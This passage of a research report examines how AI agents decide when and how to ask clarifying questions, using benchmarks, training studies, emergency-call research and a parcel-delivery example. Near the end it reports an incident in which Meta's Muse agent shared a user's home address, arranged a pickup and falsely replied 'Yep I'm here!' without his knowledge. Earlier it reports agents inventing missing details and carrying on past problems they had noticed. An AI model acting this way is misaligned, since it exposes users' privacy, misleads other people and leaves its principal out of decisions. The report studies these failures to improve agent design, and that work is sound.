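| Fault | Fall on system and database tasks (%) | Fall on API tasks (%) | Gain from asking on system and database tasks (points) |
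|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 44.3 | 18.1 | 8.9 |
| Premise | 40.8 | 33.8 | 8.4 |
| Parameter | 49.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Wording | 45.5 | 12.6 | 14.8 |

Asking clarifying questions helped most with missing parameters, probably because a single answer can supply the detail. It helped least with false premises, perhaps because the agent has to recognize that a premise might be false before it can ask about it. For example, a customer who gives directions from "the old fig tree" may not know that the tree is gone, and an agent that treats it as still standing will ask about the distance or the gate instead.

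Some of the large falls don't reflect poor judgment, because the fault changed a value in the instruction and an agent that can't ask has no way to recover the right one. The gains for GPT-5.2 are uncertain because its success rate without questions on parameter faults is 46% in one comparison and 22% in another.

In the system and database tasks that involved high-risk tools, agents avoided using these tools before asking or refusing in only about 29% of cases with a faulty premise or parameter, compared with nearly 60% of cases with an unclear goal.

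Being able to ask questions made results worse on the API tasks, lowering success by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. After a conversation, some agents stopped following the strict format that the service required. Others gave up at technical errors they could have worked around. The parcel agent could likewise learn the right house from the uncle and then fill in the courier's form incorrectly. This problem is easier to fix than a missing landmark because ordinary code can check the form.

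The agents' success also depended on who answered their questions. They succeeded in about 57% of cases with simulated users who avoided giving details, and in more than 67% with users who were logical or quick to decide. Unlike the simulated users, who knew what they wanted, the customer expecting the parcel may not know what colour the gate is now.

Two other benchmarks cover parts of the same problem. Noisy-ToolBench gives agents unclear requests that need tools. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, it found that agents make up missing details instead of asking. ClarifyMT-Bench uses longer conversations with a simulated user but gives the model no tools, according to Bao and colleagues. A wrong guess there therefore has no consequences beyond the conversation.

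### Questions that weren't needed

An agent can avoid most wrong deliveries by asking about every parcel, but customers would soon stop using it. In one pair of instructions from the AmbiK kitchen tests, a robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", with a glass mug also in the room. It should ask which mug to use only in the second case. Ivanova and colleagues found that robots typically either always asked or never did, whatever the instruction.

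They also checked whether each method kept more options open for the ambiguous version than for the clear one. The best combination of method and model did so in 44% of pairs according to their table, but they write in the text that only one method exceeded 10%. Both figures are poor. A simple method, in which the model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", often chose the intended action more reliably than the methods based on conformal prediction.

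AmbiK doesn't score what a robot asks, so a robot gets credit for asking even if it asks about the wrong thing. AmbiK also leaves out earlier conversations. If someone has just asked for the ceramic mug and then asks for "the mug", a person would know which one they mean, but the correct response on the test is still to ask.

*MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to real map use, and earlier context is central to it. It has 500 cases built from anonymised records of the map service Amap. In the paper's example, a user looks up a hospital near a railway station and then asks, "How can I get there?" If the user has just arrived by train and has no car, a good agent suggests public transport without asking.

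Twelve models used simulated versions of 22 map tools. GPT-5.3 met the highest share of the requirements users stated, 93%, but only 67% of the unstated ones. Claude Opus 4.6 met the highest share of unstated requirements, 72%.

Bai and colleagues conclude that agents ask too many questions that they could answer themselves. All the models seldom used the tool that looks up a user's profile, and all took more turns than expected. The efficiency score is

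efficiency = 1 ÷ (1 + turns taken ÷ expected turns)

so an agent that takes the expected number of turns scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.41 and 0.46, which corresponds to roughly 15 to 45% more turns than expected. The conclusion is plausible, but the score counts all of an agent's turns and not only its questions, so it can't show how many questions were unnecessary.

The choice of cases also favours agents that don't ask. Bai and colleagues kept only unstated needs that an agent could infer from the context, the user's profile or the surroundings. For the parcel, these needs would include the uncle's address in last year's order but not the current colour of his gate. The test is therefore better at detecting needless questions than at detecting failures to ask necessary ones. GPT-5.3 simulated the user, judged the results and filled in some of the tools' responses, which may have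 raised its score.

### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

Benchmarks can't measure how often people want an agent to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

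New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent work without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. When people interrupted the agent, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent may have needed to ask for some of this information earlier, though it couldn't have foreseen every correction.

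This looks very different from the near-zero rates that Su and Cardie found. The models are newer, the tasks are longer, and a user is usually there to reply. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But the data doesn't show whether the questions were useful, and Anthropic says Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself also classified the reasons for stopping.

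People ask each other clarifying questions fairly often. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions where one person followed another's instructions. This suggests that someone who gives instructions should expect some questions. The percentages can't serve as a target for agents, though, because a delivery order and a conversation don't divide into comparable units.

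Being able to interrupt an agent probably protects programmers better than it would protect the parcel's customer, because programmers can watch the agent work and run the code to check it. The customer sees only the booking and may not recognise a wrong address in time to interrupt.

### Places missing from the map

None of the benchmarks described here is designed to test what an agent does when a real place is missing from its map. The robots in AmbiK have information about every object in the room, and *LimoBench* kept only questions answerable from its map database.

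MapSatisfyBench could even hide the problem. When a search has no exact match, the software looks for a similar stored record, and if it finds none, a language model writes the tool's response. A search for the fig tree might therefore return a plausible but invented listing, which an agent might accept because it trusts the tool the test told it to use.

The nearest equivalent to a missing landmark is in a test by Luo, Wen and Wang, which Liu and colleagues describe. In some tasks the item the agent has to find is missing, and the test measures whether and how quickly the agent stops. Part of the test uses a simulated online shop. A missing product is an easier case than a missing landmark because the shop's catalogue lists everything it sells, whereas maps leave out some places that exist.

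Researchers could test this by adapting the paired tasks in AgentAbstain. Both versions of the task would include the same instruction and the café. In one version, the map would also label the corner where the fig tree stood, and the agent should book the van to that corner. In the other, the label would be missing, and the agent should ask or look for another source. An agent would fail if it booked the van to the café or if it asked in both versions.

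### The likeliest failure with an address

Noticing a problem without asking about it has the most direct evidence of the three failures. Su and Cardie measured it on the same questions, and the records from AgentAbstain show newer agents mentioning a problem and carrying on. The models in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* behaved similarly when they called a concept fake but let it influence their rankings. No study here compares how often current agents do this with how often they don't notice at all. The evidence for needless questions is weaker because it relies on turn counts and older models.

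With addresses, though, the greater danger is probably that the agent doesn't notice the ambiguity. In the tests, the agent can find the problem in the material it is given, such as a missing date in the instruction or a conflict between two records. The parcel agent finds a café with a matching name and has no sign that it may be the wrong one, so it could do well on every test in this section and still send the parcel there.

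The results for software and text are better evidence of how agents behave than of how often they would fail with addresses. Mistakes with addresses may also be harder to undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions in a sample from its API were irreversible, and programmers can often undo a mistake, but a courier may not be able to recover a parcel left with a stranger.

Having a model check whether an instruction is ambiguous before booking anything would hardly help with the models that Su and Cardie tested. Suppose 10 of 100 delivery instructions are ambiguous. At the average rates in their study, the check would flag about 6 of those 10 and about 44 of the 90 clear ones. Only 12% of the flagged instructions would be ambiguous, compared with 10% of all instructions. Newer models may do much better, but a courier company should test the check on ordinary local addresses first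 and count the false alarms.

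## Asking a question the person can answer

An agent that notices a problem with an address and decides a question is worth asking still has to choose which question to ask. If it asks "Could you give me more details?", the customer may just repeat that it's the house near the old fig tree.

### How two people settle on the same thing

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how two people come to agree on what a description refers to. Eight pairs of students took part, with a screen between the two partners. Each partner had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are figures built from seven simple shapes and have no agreed names. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put the same cards in that order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with a new order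 each time.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". Directors went from speaking 3.7 times per figure to about once, and the error rate was only 2%.

In the first round, the matchers asked for more detail on 36% of placements. On 37%, they suggested a detail themselves and asked the director to confirm it, as in "kind of standing up?" By the sixth round, these figures had fallen to 3% and 2%.

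Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by "least collaborative effort", meaning the two people try to keep their combined work low. A speaker can start with a rough description because the listener will point out what is missing. A listener who asks "Putting a shoe on?" helps more than one who asks "What?", because the speaker learns which part to explain.

Someone writing for a distant reader has to foresee every misunderstanding, unlike someone in a conversation. Delivery instructions are usually written for a distant reader, but an agent that can ask a question makes the exchange more like a conversation.

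The students also preferred to describe figures by their lasting features. About 90% of later descriptions relied only on features such as a figure's shape, and 2% relied only on temporary ones, such as its position in the previous round. Similarly, an agent trying to find an address is safer asking about a church or a bend in the road than about the colour of a gate.

The experiment was easier than finding the uncle's house in two ways. Both students had all 12 figures in front of them, so the right one was always among the candidates. They also had six rounds, while a customer may send only one parcel.

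A question about a place can be answered at several scales. If the customer is asked where her uncle lives, she could truthfully name the country, the town or the second gate past the pharmacy. People usually work out which answer would help by considering where the listener is and what the listener is trying to do. An agent has to make clear in its question how specific the answer should be, for example by naming the street it has already found.

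### How much a question tells the agent

Suppose a customer asks for a delivery to "the clinic" in a town with four clinics, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Call them A, B, C and D. The usual measure of the agent's uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each clinic. Here H is about 1.85 bits. The information gain of a question is the amount by which it reduces H, averaged over the possible replies. If people always answer a yes/no question correctly, the gain is

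−q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

where q is the chance of a "yes". This is highest, at 1 bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

How often the agent would choose the right clinic after asking a question may matter more. Without asking, its best guess is clinic A, which is right 40% of the time. After asking, it can pick the most likely clinic that fits the reply.

| What the question separates | Information gain (bits) | Chance of a correct guess afterwards |
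|---|---|---|
| A and D from B and C | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| A from the rest | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| B from the rest | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| A and B from C and D | 0.88 | 0.6 |

The most informative question is not necessarily the most useful. The first three questions are equally good for a single guess, although their information gains differ. The last two have the same gain, but only one of them separates A from B, the two most likely clinics.

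An even split may not be the quickest way to reach certainty. The agent always needs two questions if it starts with the even split. If it starts with "Is it A?" and then asks about B if necessary, it needs 1.9 questions on average. "Is it A?" also settles the matter immediately 40% of the time, while the answer to the even split never makes the agent more than 80% sure.

These figures assume that people can answer correctly. Suppose the even-split question asks whether the clinic is north of the river, and people get this wrong one time in five because the river winds through the town. The gain falls from 1 bit to 0.28, and the chance of a correct guess falls from 0.7 to 0.56. The question in the last row would then be better, with a 0.6 chance of a correct guess, if it asked about something everyone in town knows.

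### Training models to ask

An agent can do these calculations only if it has a list of candidates and can predict how the person will reply. Many requests don't come with a list, so researchers have trained models with scores the researchers calculate after the reply, when they already know the right answer.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a method called CIGAsk. Their main test uses questions about financial tables. In a typical one, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask up to three clarifying questions before answering, and GPT-4o plays the user, who knows which year is meant.

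To score a clarifying question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted:

score = ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.9, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the user only repeats the request, the score is close to zero. In one example, the untrained model asked for more context, learned nothing new and gave a wrong total, while the trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

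The training reward is a mark for the final answer plus 0.3 times this score. To teach the model when to ask, the reward also adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

The table compares versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the wording of the final answer matches that of the correct answer.

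| Version | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests (%) | Asked about clear requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer at once | 0.312 | 0 | 0 |
| Told to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100 | 100 |
| Told to choose | 0.481 | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Trained only on example conversations | 0.581 | 0 | 0 |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| CIGAsk without the score for replies | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
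| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |

The model learns to ask mostly from the reward for when to ask. Scoring the replies makes its questions more useful. This scoring mattered more in a 3-billion-parameter version, where almost all answers after a question were wrong without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be partly chance.

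CIGAsk still asks too often. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, roughly six in ten of its questions would go to people whose requests were clear.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, a clarifier, to work alongside an agent that uses tools. The tasks simulate customer service for a shop and an airline. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent.

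The ideal question is the one with the highest expected information gain, but finding it would require the clarifier to consider every possible goal and reply. Deng and colleagues instead score each exchange by how much it raises the log-probability of the user's true goal, divided by the length of the goal's text. Asking nothing scores zero, so a question that only adds confusion scores worse than no question. The simulated user gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the clarifier could earn a high score by asking anything.

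Averaged over five agents, the clarifier raised the share of completed tasks from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task. A larger, untrained clarifier asked about twice as many questions and lowered the share to 23.0%. In a separate comparison with one agent, the share was 15.4% without any questions and 13.2% with a clarifier trained on another model's ratings of question quality, so a question can read well without helping the agent complete the task.

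The same agent finished only 18% of its tasks when it had the complete request from the start. With the trained clarifier it finished 17.8%, so the clarifier made up for nearly all of the loss from vague instructions. Most of the remaining failures had other causes.

The two methods use different models for scoring. When Li and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with the model in training, the answer score fell to 0.607. Deng and colleagues used the model in training and still got steady improvement. This may be because their clarifier only asks questions, while CIGAsk also has to answer them, but neither study establishes this.

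A robot has to ask and act in the same task. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained one in simulated homes by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. Its instruction might be to bring "the cup" when there are several. It explores, asks yes/no questions about an object's appearance, location or size, and fetches the one it believes the user wants. Its reward at each step is

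success + completed subgoal + useful question − question over the limit − small cost per step

A language model is told which cup the user wants and identifies useful questions in advance. If four cups of different colours stand on the same table, "Is it the red cup?" earns a reward but "Is it on the table?" doesn't. Asking whether the uncle's gate is black would be just as useless, since both candidate houses have a black gate.

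The robot succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in new homes and 65.2% of tasks with new kinds of ambiguity. The same model trained only on examples succeeded in 48.2% and 34.1%. Without the reward for useful questions, the robot's success rate fell to 34.9% and 16.5%. The robot still asked about two and a half times as many questions as necessary.

In the same study, GPT-4o succeeded in 96.2% of tasks in new homes when it had worked examples and a complete written list of the objects and their locations. Its success rate fell to 61.8% when it had to explore to find the objects. For addresses, finding the right candidates may likewise matter more than the wording of the question.

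Prompting is an alternative to training that needs fewer resources. Matsnev used a prompt that separates an agent's rating of how incomplete the request is from its confidence in the next action, because a single confidence figure mixes the two. For example, the parcel agent could have high confidence that its booking for the café would go through but low confidence that the customer meant the café.

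This approach raised F1 for deciding when to ask by about 0.28, averaged over five models, compared with a prompt that asked for only one confidence figure. Results varied widely between models. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on about 83% of the incomplete requests, and GPT-5.1 on about 11%. Agents received the full request as soon as they asked for clarification, so the test can't show whether their questions were well chosen.

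The simulated users in the three training studies know exactly what they want. A model trained on addresses with users like these would probably learn to ask for the house number or the coordinates, because a simulated customer would always have them.

### What emergency calls show about location questions

People often don't have the detail they are asked for. In *Information problems arising from location enquiries in Estonian emergency calls*, Upser analysed 140 questions and answers about location from 50 calls. About 44% of the answers were problematic, and 90% of those had a problem with the information itself. The table breaks down this 90%.

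| Problem with the information | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The caller didn't have it | 30 |
| The caller had it but didn't convey it well enough | 30 |
| The caller saw the place and the call-taker saw only a map | 20 |
| It was out of date | 9 |
| The caller was unsure of it | 9 |
| It didn't exist | 2 |

These problems need different follow-up questions. If a caller knows the answer but explains it badly, a more specific question may help. If they don't know the street name, asking for it again wastes time, and the call-taker has to ask about something else. Developers could also use such figures to make simulated users more realistic, by having some not know the answer or give an outdated one.

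Emergency services have standard questions for callers who can't give an address. A US county's guide, *If I call 911 what will they ask me*, lists cross streets, landmarks, business names, parks and nearby house numbers. It also suggests that callers indoors look at a piece of mail. IAED Journal's *Cellphone trouble* advises dispatchers to ask for landmarks or other distinguishing features. Callers can find most of these details by looking around.

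*Local expertise and landmarks in place reformulations during emergency medical calls*, a study of South African ambulance calls, found that landmarks appear to make calls more efficient. It also found that call-takers had trouble matching callers' descriptions to the options in their computer program. An agent filling in a courier's booking form has the same difficulty, and it should solve it without asking the customer to describe the address in the form's terms.

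The best evidence on wording comes from the Dutch national emergency call centre, where call-takers tried two kinds of question in more than 2,000 calls. Callers gave the expected kind of answer more often when the question offered alternatives than when it was open. The experiment dealt with how callers present their emergency, so it is only indirect evidence about location questions. Delivery companies don't seem to have published a similar comparison.

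### Questions for the customer and her uncle

If a pharmacy stands between the parcel agent's two candidate houses, the agent could ask the customer, "Coming from the old fig tree, is your uncle's house before the pharmacy, after it, or somewhere else?"

This question distinguishes between the two most likely houses. It uses the customer's own name for the tree and a landmark she may remember, and she doesn't need to know the house number or measure 150 metres. She may not remember the pharmacy if it opened after her last visit, so the agent should choose an older building if it can.

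The options have to include "somewhere else." Without it, a customer whose uncle lives on another street would have to pick a wrong house or ignore the question. She also needs to be able to say she doesn't know, or she may guess to be polite.

The agent should keep the list of options short and describe each place by something the customer would recognise. A street photograph could help, but an old one may show a gate or a shop that has since changed.

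The agent can instead ask the uncle about what he can see from his door, such as what is opposite his gate or which neighbouring business a driver would see first. It can also ask him to share his phone's location, but it should check the result against his description because phone locations are often tens of metres off.

### Reading the answer back

Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" in *Grounding in communication* for the work people do to establish that they have understood each other. This is broader than connecting a phrase to its referent, and it includes giving the speaker evidence of what the listener understood. For the parcel, the agent gives that evidence by describing the house it chose.

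Emergency call-takers do this too. *Guide for emergency call takers US* (2021), a training leaflet from the location-code company what3words, tells them to check similar-sounding words with the caller, as in "Was it wing or wins?" They then look at a satellite image and ask about the caller's surroundings, such as whether they are under the trees in a park. The leaflet comes from a vendor and has no data on how well this works, but the second check is sensible because it doesn't depend on the words the caller gave.

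The agent should describe the place in the booking and add a detail the customer hasn't mentioned: "The van will go to the house just after the pharmacy, opposite the school. Is that your uncle's?" It could easily repeat her own words instead: "So that's 150 metres east of the old fig tree, the house with the black gate?" She would say yes to that even if the booking were for the café. Describing the booked place would also catch a copying error, such as the one that sent the builders in Nanjing to flat 1802.

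Asking someone to confirm coordinates is no use, since hardly anyone would notice a wrong digit. A full street address is little better if nobody in the family uses it.

### When the answer is missing or wrong

A customer sending a gift may never have been to the recipient's town and may only be passing on directions from a message. In that case, asking her about the street won't help. The agent can instead ask who wrote the directions, whether she has the original message, or whether the agent may contact the recipient.

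People also give wrong answers with confidence, so a reply should change the agent's probabilities without replacing them. The rule is

new probability of a place = p × r ÷ sum of p × r over all the places

where p is the old probability of the place and r is the chance of getting that reply if the place is the right one. Before the pharmacy question, the agent gives the farther house 0.7, the closer one 0.2 and neither 0.1. Suppose the customer gives the right reply 80% of the time, and each of the two wrong ones 10% of the time.

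If she replies "after the pharmacy", the probability of the farther house rises to about 0.95, above the 0.85 the agent needed to book an ordinary parcel without another question. If she replies "before", the probability of the closer house rises only to 0.67, and the farther one still has 0.29. That answer conflicts with the agent's other evidence, and the agent should find out why before it books anything. She may have imagined walking from the other end of the street.

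Asking her the same question again is a weak check, because she will probably make the same mistake. A better check is to ask the uncle, or to ask her about something unrelated to the pharmacy, such as which side of the street the house is on.

Asking more questions doesn't always help. When Deng and colleagues raised the number of questions allowed per task, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra conversation distracted the agent. Ramrakhya and colleagues found that robots allowed to ask more questions succeeded more often, but also asked more than they needed to. Both studies used simulated users, who never lose patience, so neither result fully reflects the burden on a real person.

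In emergencies, callers often think that questions are delaying help, and some become angry. A dispatcher can explain that an ambulance is already on its way. The parcel agent can similarly tell the customer that it has reserved a van and needs one detail before the van leaves. *Eesti hädaabikõned*, a doctoral thesis on Estonian emergency calls, found that most problems came from exchanging and checking information, though, and fewer from callers' emotions.

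The agent should also avoid asking the customer the same question next month. In experiments where pairs of people matched tangram figures, they needed fewer words each round because they reused descriptions they had already agreed on. If the customer allows it, the agent can save "my uncle's house" with the confirmed location and the date, and next time ask only whether he has moved.

For this first parcel, one question to the customer and one to her uncle is probably a reasonable limit. If she can't remember the pharmacy and he doesn't answer his phone, rewording the question won't help, and the agent needs to ask someone else who knows the street.

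## Handing the decision to someone with local knowledge

The customer doesn't remember the pharmacy, and her uncle hasn't picked up the phone. The parcel agent still has two possible houses and has to find somebody else to decide between them. The people it could ask differ in what they know about the street and in what they have the right to decide.

| Person | What they probably know | What they can authorise |
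|---|---|---|
| The customer | What she meant and what the parcel is worth | Spending her money, changing or cancelling the order |
| Her uncle | Where he lives, the colour of his gate today, when he is home | Where the courier leaves his parcel, who gets his address and phone number |
| A courier | What the street looks like now, where earlier parcels went | Leaving the parcel or bringing it back, within company rules |
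| A dispatcher | Which courier knows the area, what the company's records show | Holding the parcel or changing the route |
| A resident or shopkeeper | Where the tree stood, who lives in which house | Nothing to do with the parcel |

The customer has the most authority over the order but may know the least about the street as it is today. A shopkeeper on the corner may know exactly where the recipient lives but can't agree to a stranger's visit on the recipient's behalf. The agent may therefore need one person to find the house and another to approve the delivery. In an emergency, approval is mostly unnecessary because a dispatcher can send an ambulance without waiting for anyone's permission.

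Asking a resident for help can also reveal who the agent is looking for. If the agent asks the shopkeeper which house is the uncle's, the shopkeeper learns that someone is looking for him. A driver holding a parcel has an obvious reason to ask, but a phone call from an AI agent is harder to tell apart from a call by somebody trying to track the uncle down. The agent should therefore start by asking where the old fig tree stood, which reveals nothing about him.

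An agent that hands an address to a human who doesn't know the area may get no help. Indian lenders, for example, compare the address on a loan application with the borrower's documents, and Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 30% of applications fail this check. The staff work in a central office and have no way of knowing that "PPR" and "Purva Park Ridge" are the same housing community in Bangalore. The lender then has to ask for more documents or send somebody to look, which delays the loan by days and occasionally by months.

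### How couriers finish an incomplete address

At JD Logistics, software picks the delivery station and couriers find the door from the written address. The software's mistakes are cheap. Yang and colleagues estimate that JD's roughly 25,000 misrouted parcels a day cost more than $2 million a year, or about 22 cents per misrouted parcel. That seems to cover only the extra transfers between stations, not the time couriers spend looking for a door.

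In India that search is a large part of the job. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe drivers who stop several times to phone the recipient or ask for directions on the road and in nearby shops. They report that the last stretch, from the local delivery centre to the door, makes up 35% of delivery costs in India (30% in one of the paper's captions), compared with 10 to 12% in Western countries. The Western figure comes from private conversations with people at Amazon, FedEx and Staples.

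The 15 to 45 minutes of searching in the Agartala example can't be typical. Delhivery's couriers delivered 22 to 27 packages per shift when the company sorted parcels by postcode. An eight-hour shift would leave 18 to 22 minutes per package, including driving.

When Delhivery began sorting by locality instead, couriers delivered 35 to 40 packages per shift. Each delivery centre's area shrank from 50–300 square kilometres to 3–25. The paper credits shorter distances and better routes. Local knowledge may also have helped, since someone who works the same few streets every day soon learns which landmarks people mean, but the figures don't show how much each factor contributed. Either explanation gives an agent reason to send a parcel to a small local depot even when it isn't sure which house is meant.

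Bhattacharya and colleagues also estimate that poor addresses cost India $10 to 14 billion a year, including $6 to 8 billion in logistics. They don't show the calculation, and one of them worked for Delhivery, which would gain from better addresses. Their example of a single online order is easier to follow. Better location data would save 20 rupees (about 31 US cents at the paper's exchange rate) of the 150 that a delivery costs.

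All these figures date from 2018 or earlier. Customers can now share their location from a phone more easily, so searches may have become shorter. Newer measurements of drivers' search time are hard to find. The Universal Postal Union's 2025 estimate covers successful first delivery attempts, not search time.

### What the agent should pass on

A handover should give the dispatcher enough to disagree with the agent. For the parcel, it could read:

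> Do you or the courier know which house this customer means? She wrote "150 metres east of the old fig tree, the house with the black gate". The tree is gone, but three other local addresses suggest it stood at the marked corner. House A, just after the pharmacy, has a black gate in a street photograph and is about 150 metres from the corner. House B, just before the pharmacy, also has a black gate and is slightly closer. It could be neither. A café across town is called The Old Fig Tree, but its position doesn't fit the other addresses. The customer doesn't remember the pharmacy, and her uncle hasn't answered his phone. If nobody replies by 5 pm, the parcel stays at the depot and I will tell the customer.

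The customer's words come first, unchanged, because they may mean more to the dispatcher than to the agent. The evidence for each house lets a reader spot a mistake in the agent's reasoning. For instance, someone who knows that the school moved last year would see that one of the three addresses no longer points to the right corner. Mentioning the café keeps the dispatcher from finding it in a search and sending the van there.

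The last sentence matters because dispatchers are busy and some messages will go unread. If the agent books House A when nobody objects, it is still guessing, but the record makes the guess look approved. Holding an ordinary parcel until the next day does little harm. Holding medicine that the uncle needs tonight could be the worst choice, so the agent should phone a second person well before the deadline. It should decide what to do about a missing reply when it writes the handover, while there is still time to reach someone.

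With only a coordinate, the courier would lose nearly every chance to catch the agent's mistake. If the agent had settled on the café and sent just a pin, the courier would arrive at a real building in the right spot and have no reason to doubt it. If the label also included the customer's phrase, a courier who grew up in the town would know before leaving the depot that the tree stood somewhere else, and even a newcomer would notice that the café has no black gate.

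A pin also doesn't show how the agent chose it. Coordinates with five decimal places look the same whether they came from the uncle's phone or from a guess about a tree, and once the software has discarded the original words, nobody who handles the delivery later can recover them from the pin. Shortening the text, which AddrLLM's training discourages, also loses information, though less of it. If the shortened address omits "Eastern door", the point on the map may hardly move, but a courier standing outside won't know which door to use.

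Courier booking forms don't always have a field for an informal address. The form in the parcel example takes a street address or a pin. If it also has a field for delivery notes, the agent should put the phrase there. Otherwise, the agent can ask the customer to write it on the box.

### Whether a local person will overrule the software

Handing the decision to someone with local knowledge helps only if they use it. The lead agent in the Atlanta raid had surveyed the right house a few days earlier but still followed his GPS device to the wrong one. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) covers 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices. These reports can't show how often drivers follow bad directions, because news outlets rarely cover drivers who ignore such directions and arrive safely.

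In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than those working without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always accurate. A dispatcher who sees "House A" at the top of a message could make the same mistake, though someone who has walked a street for twenty years may trust their memory more than a student trusts an unfamiliar instrument panel.

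Even occasional approval without checking can cancel the benefit of deferring. The earlier sums for the parcel assumed a 1% chance of error after a human took over. Suppose the dispatcher approves the agent's first choice unread in a share *s* of cases. That choice is wrong 30% of the time, so the chance of error becomes

0.3 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s)

If *s* is 50%, this is 15.5%, and the expected cost of leaving the medicine delivery decision to the dispatcher rises from 11 to about 84, compared with 27 for asking the customer. The dispatcher is the better choice only if *s* is below about 11%.

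One remedy is for the agent to show the dispatcher only the customer's words, ask where to take the parcel, and show its own candidates after the dispatcher answers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think*. Making people think before they accepted an AI suggestion reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A dispatcher with a hundred parcels to clear would probably dislike the extra step too. It is worth the trouble for medicine but not for leaflets.

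A courier company could also measure how often dispatchers approve a wrong address by mixing in old deliveries whose correct address it knows and listing a wrong house first. The same test would reveal dispatchers who don't know the area, because they may reject the wrong house and then choose another wrong one.

### The right address in the wrong hands

An agent can identify a place correctly and still be wrong to act on it. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Later that month Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup, all without his knowledge.

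Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the times from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at around 9:15 pm. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!" to him, although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

David Singleton of Meta's AI division first responded that in similar cases the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed this, saying that Muse asked him about the sale only after the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, at that stage, the screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

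The explanation came in October. Robb had chosen to "always allow" Muse's access to Marketplace, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that this permission covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", but Meta acknowledged a different error: Muse seemed to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price for another item. Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

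Meta's finding and Robb's complaint can both be true. He had given permission, but he thought it covered answering questions, and he expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or invited anyone over. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that at launch Meta described a separate program, Sentinel, which must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet and prompts the user when it determines that is necessary. Such a check offers little protection if the user has already approved every message of a certain kind.

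The permission covered all Marketplace messages, but it should have depended on the consequences of each message. It treated "Yes, it's still available" the same as "come to my building tonight." An agent could have standing permission to send the first but ask again before sending any message that reveals a home address or brings someone to the door. Someone selling thirty items would find those prompts tiresome, but could instead give standing permission to arrange pickups at a public place. The agent would still have to check that the seller can be there, which in this case only Robb could have told it.

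This was one sale, so it is not evidence of how often agents do this. But it shows that an agent can defer to a human once, in advance, and still leave that person out of the decision they cared about.

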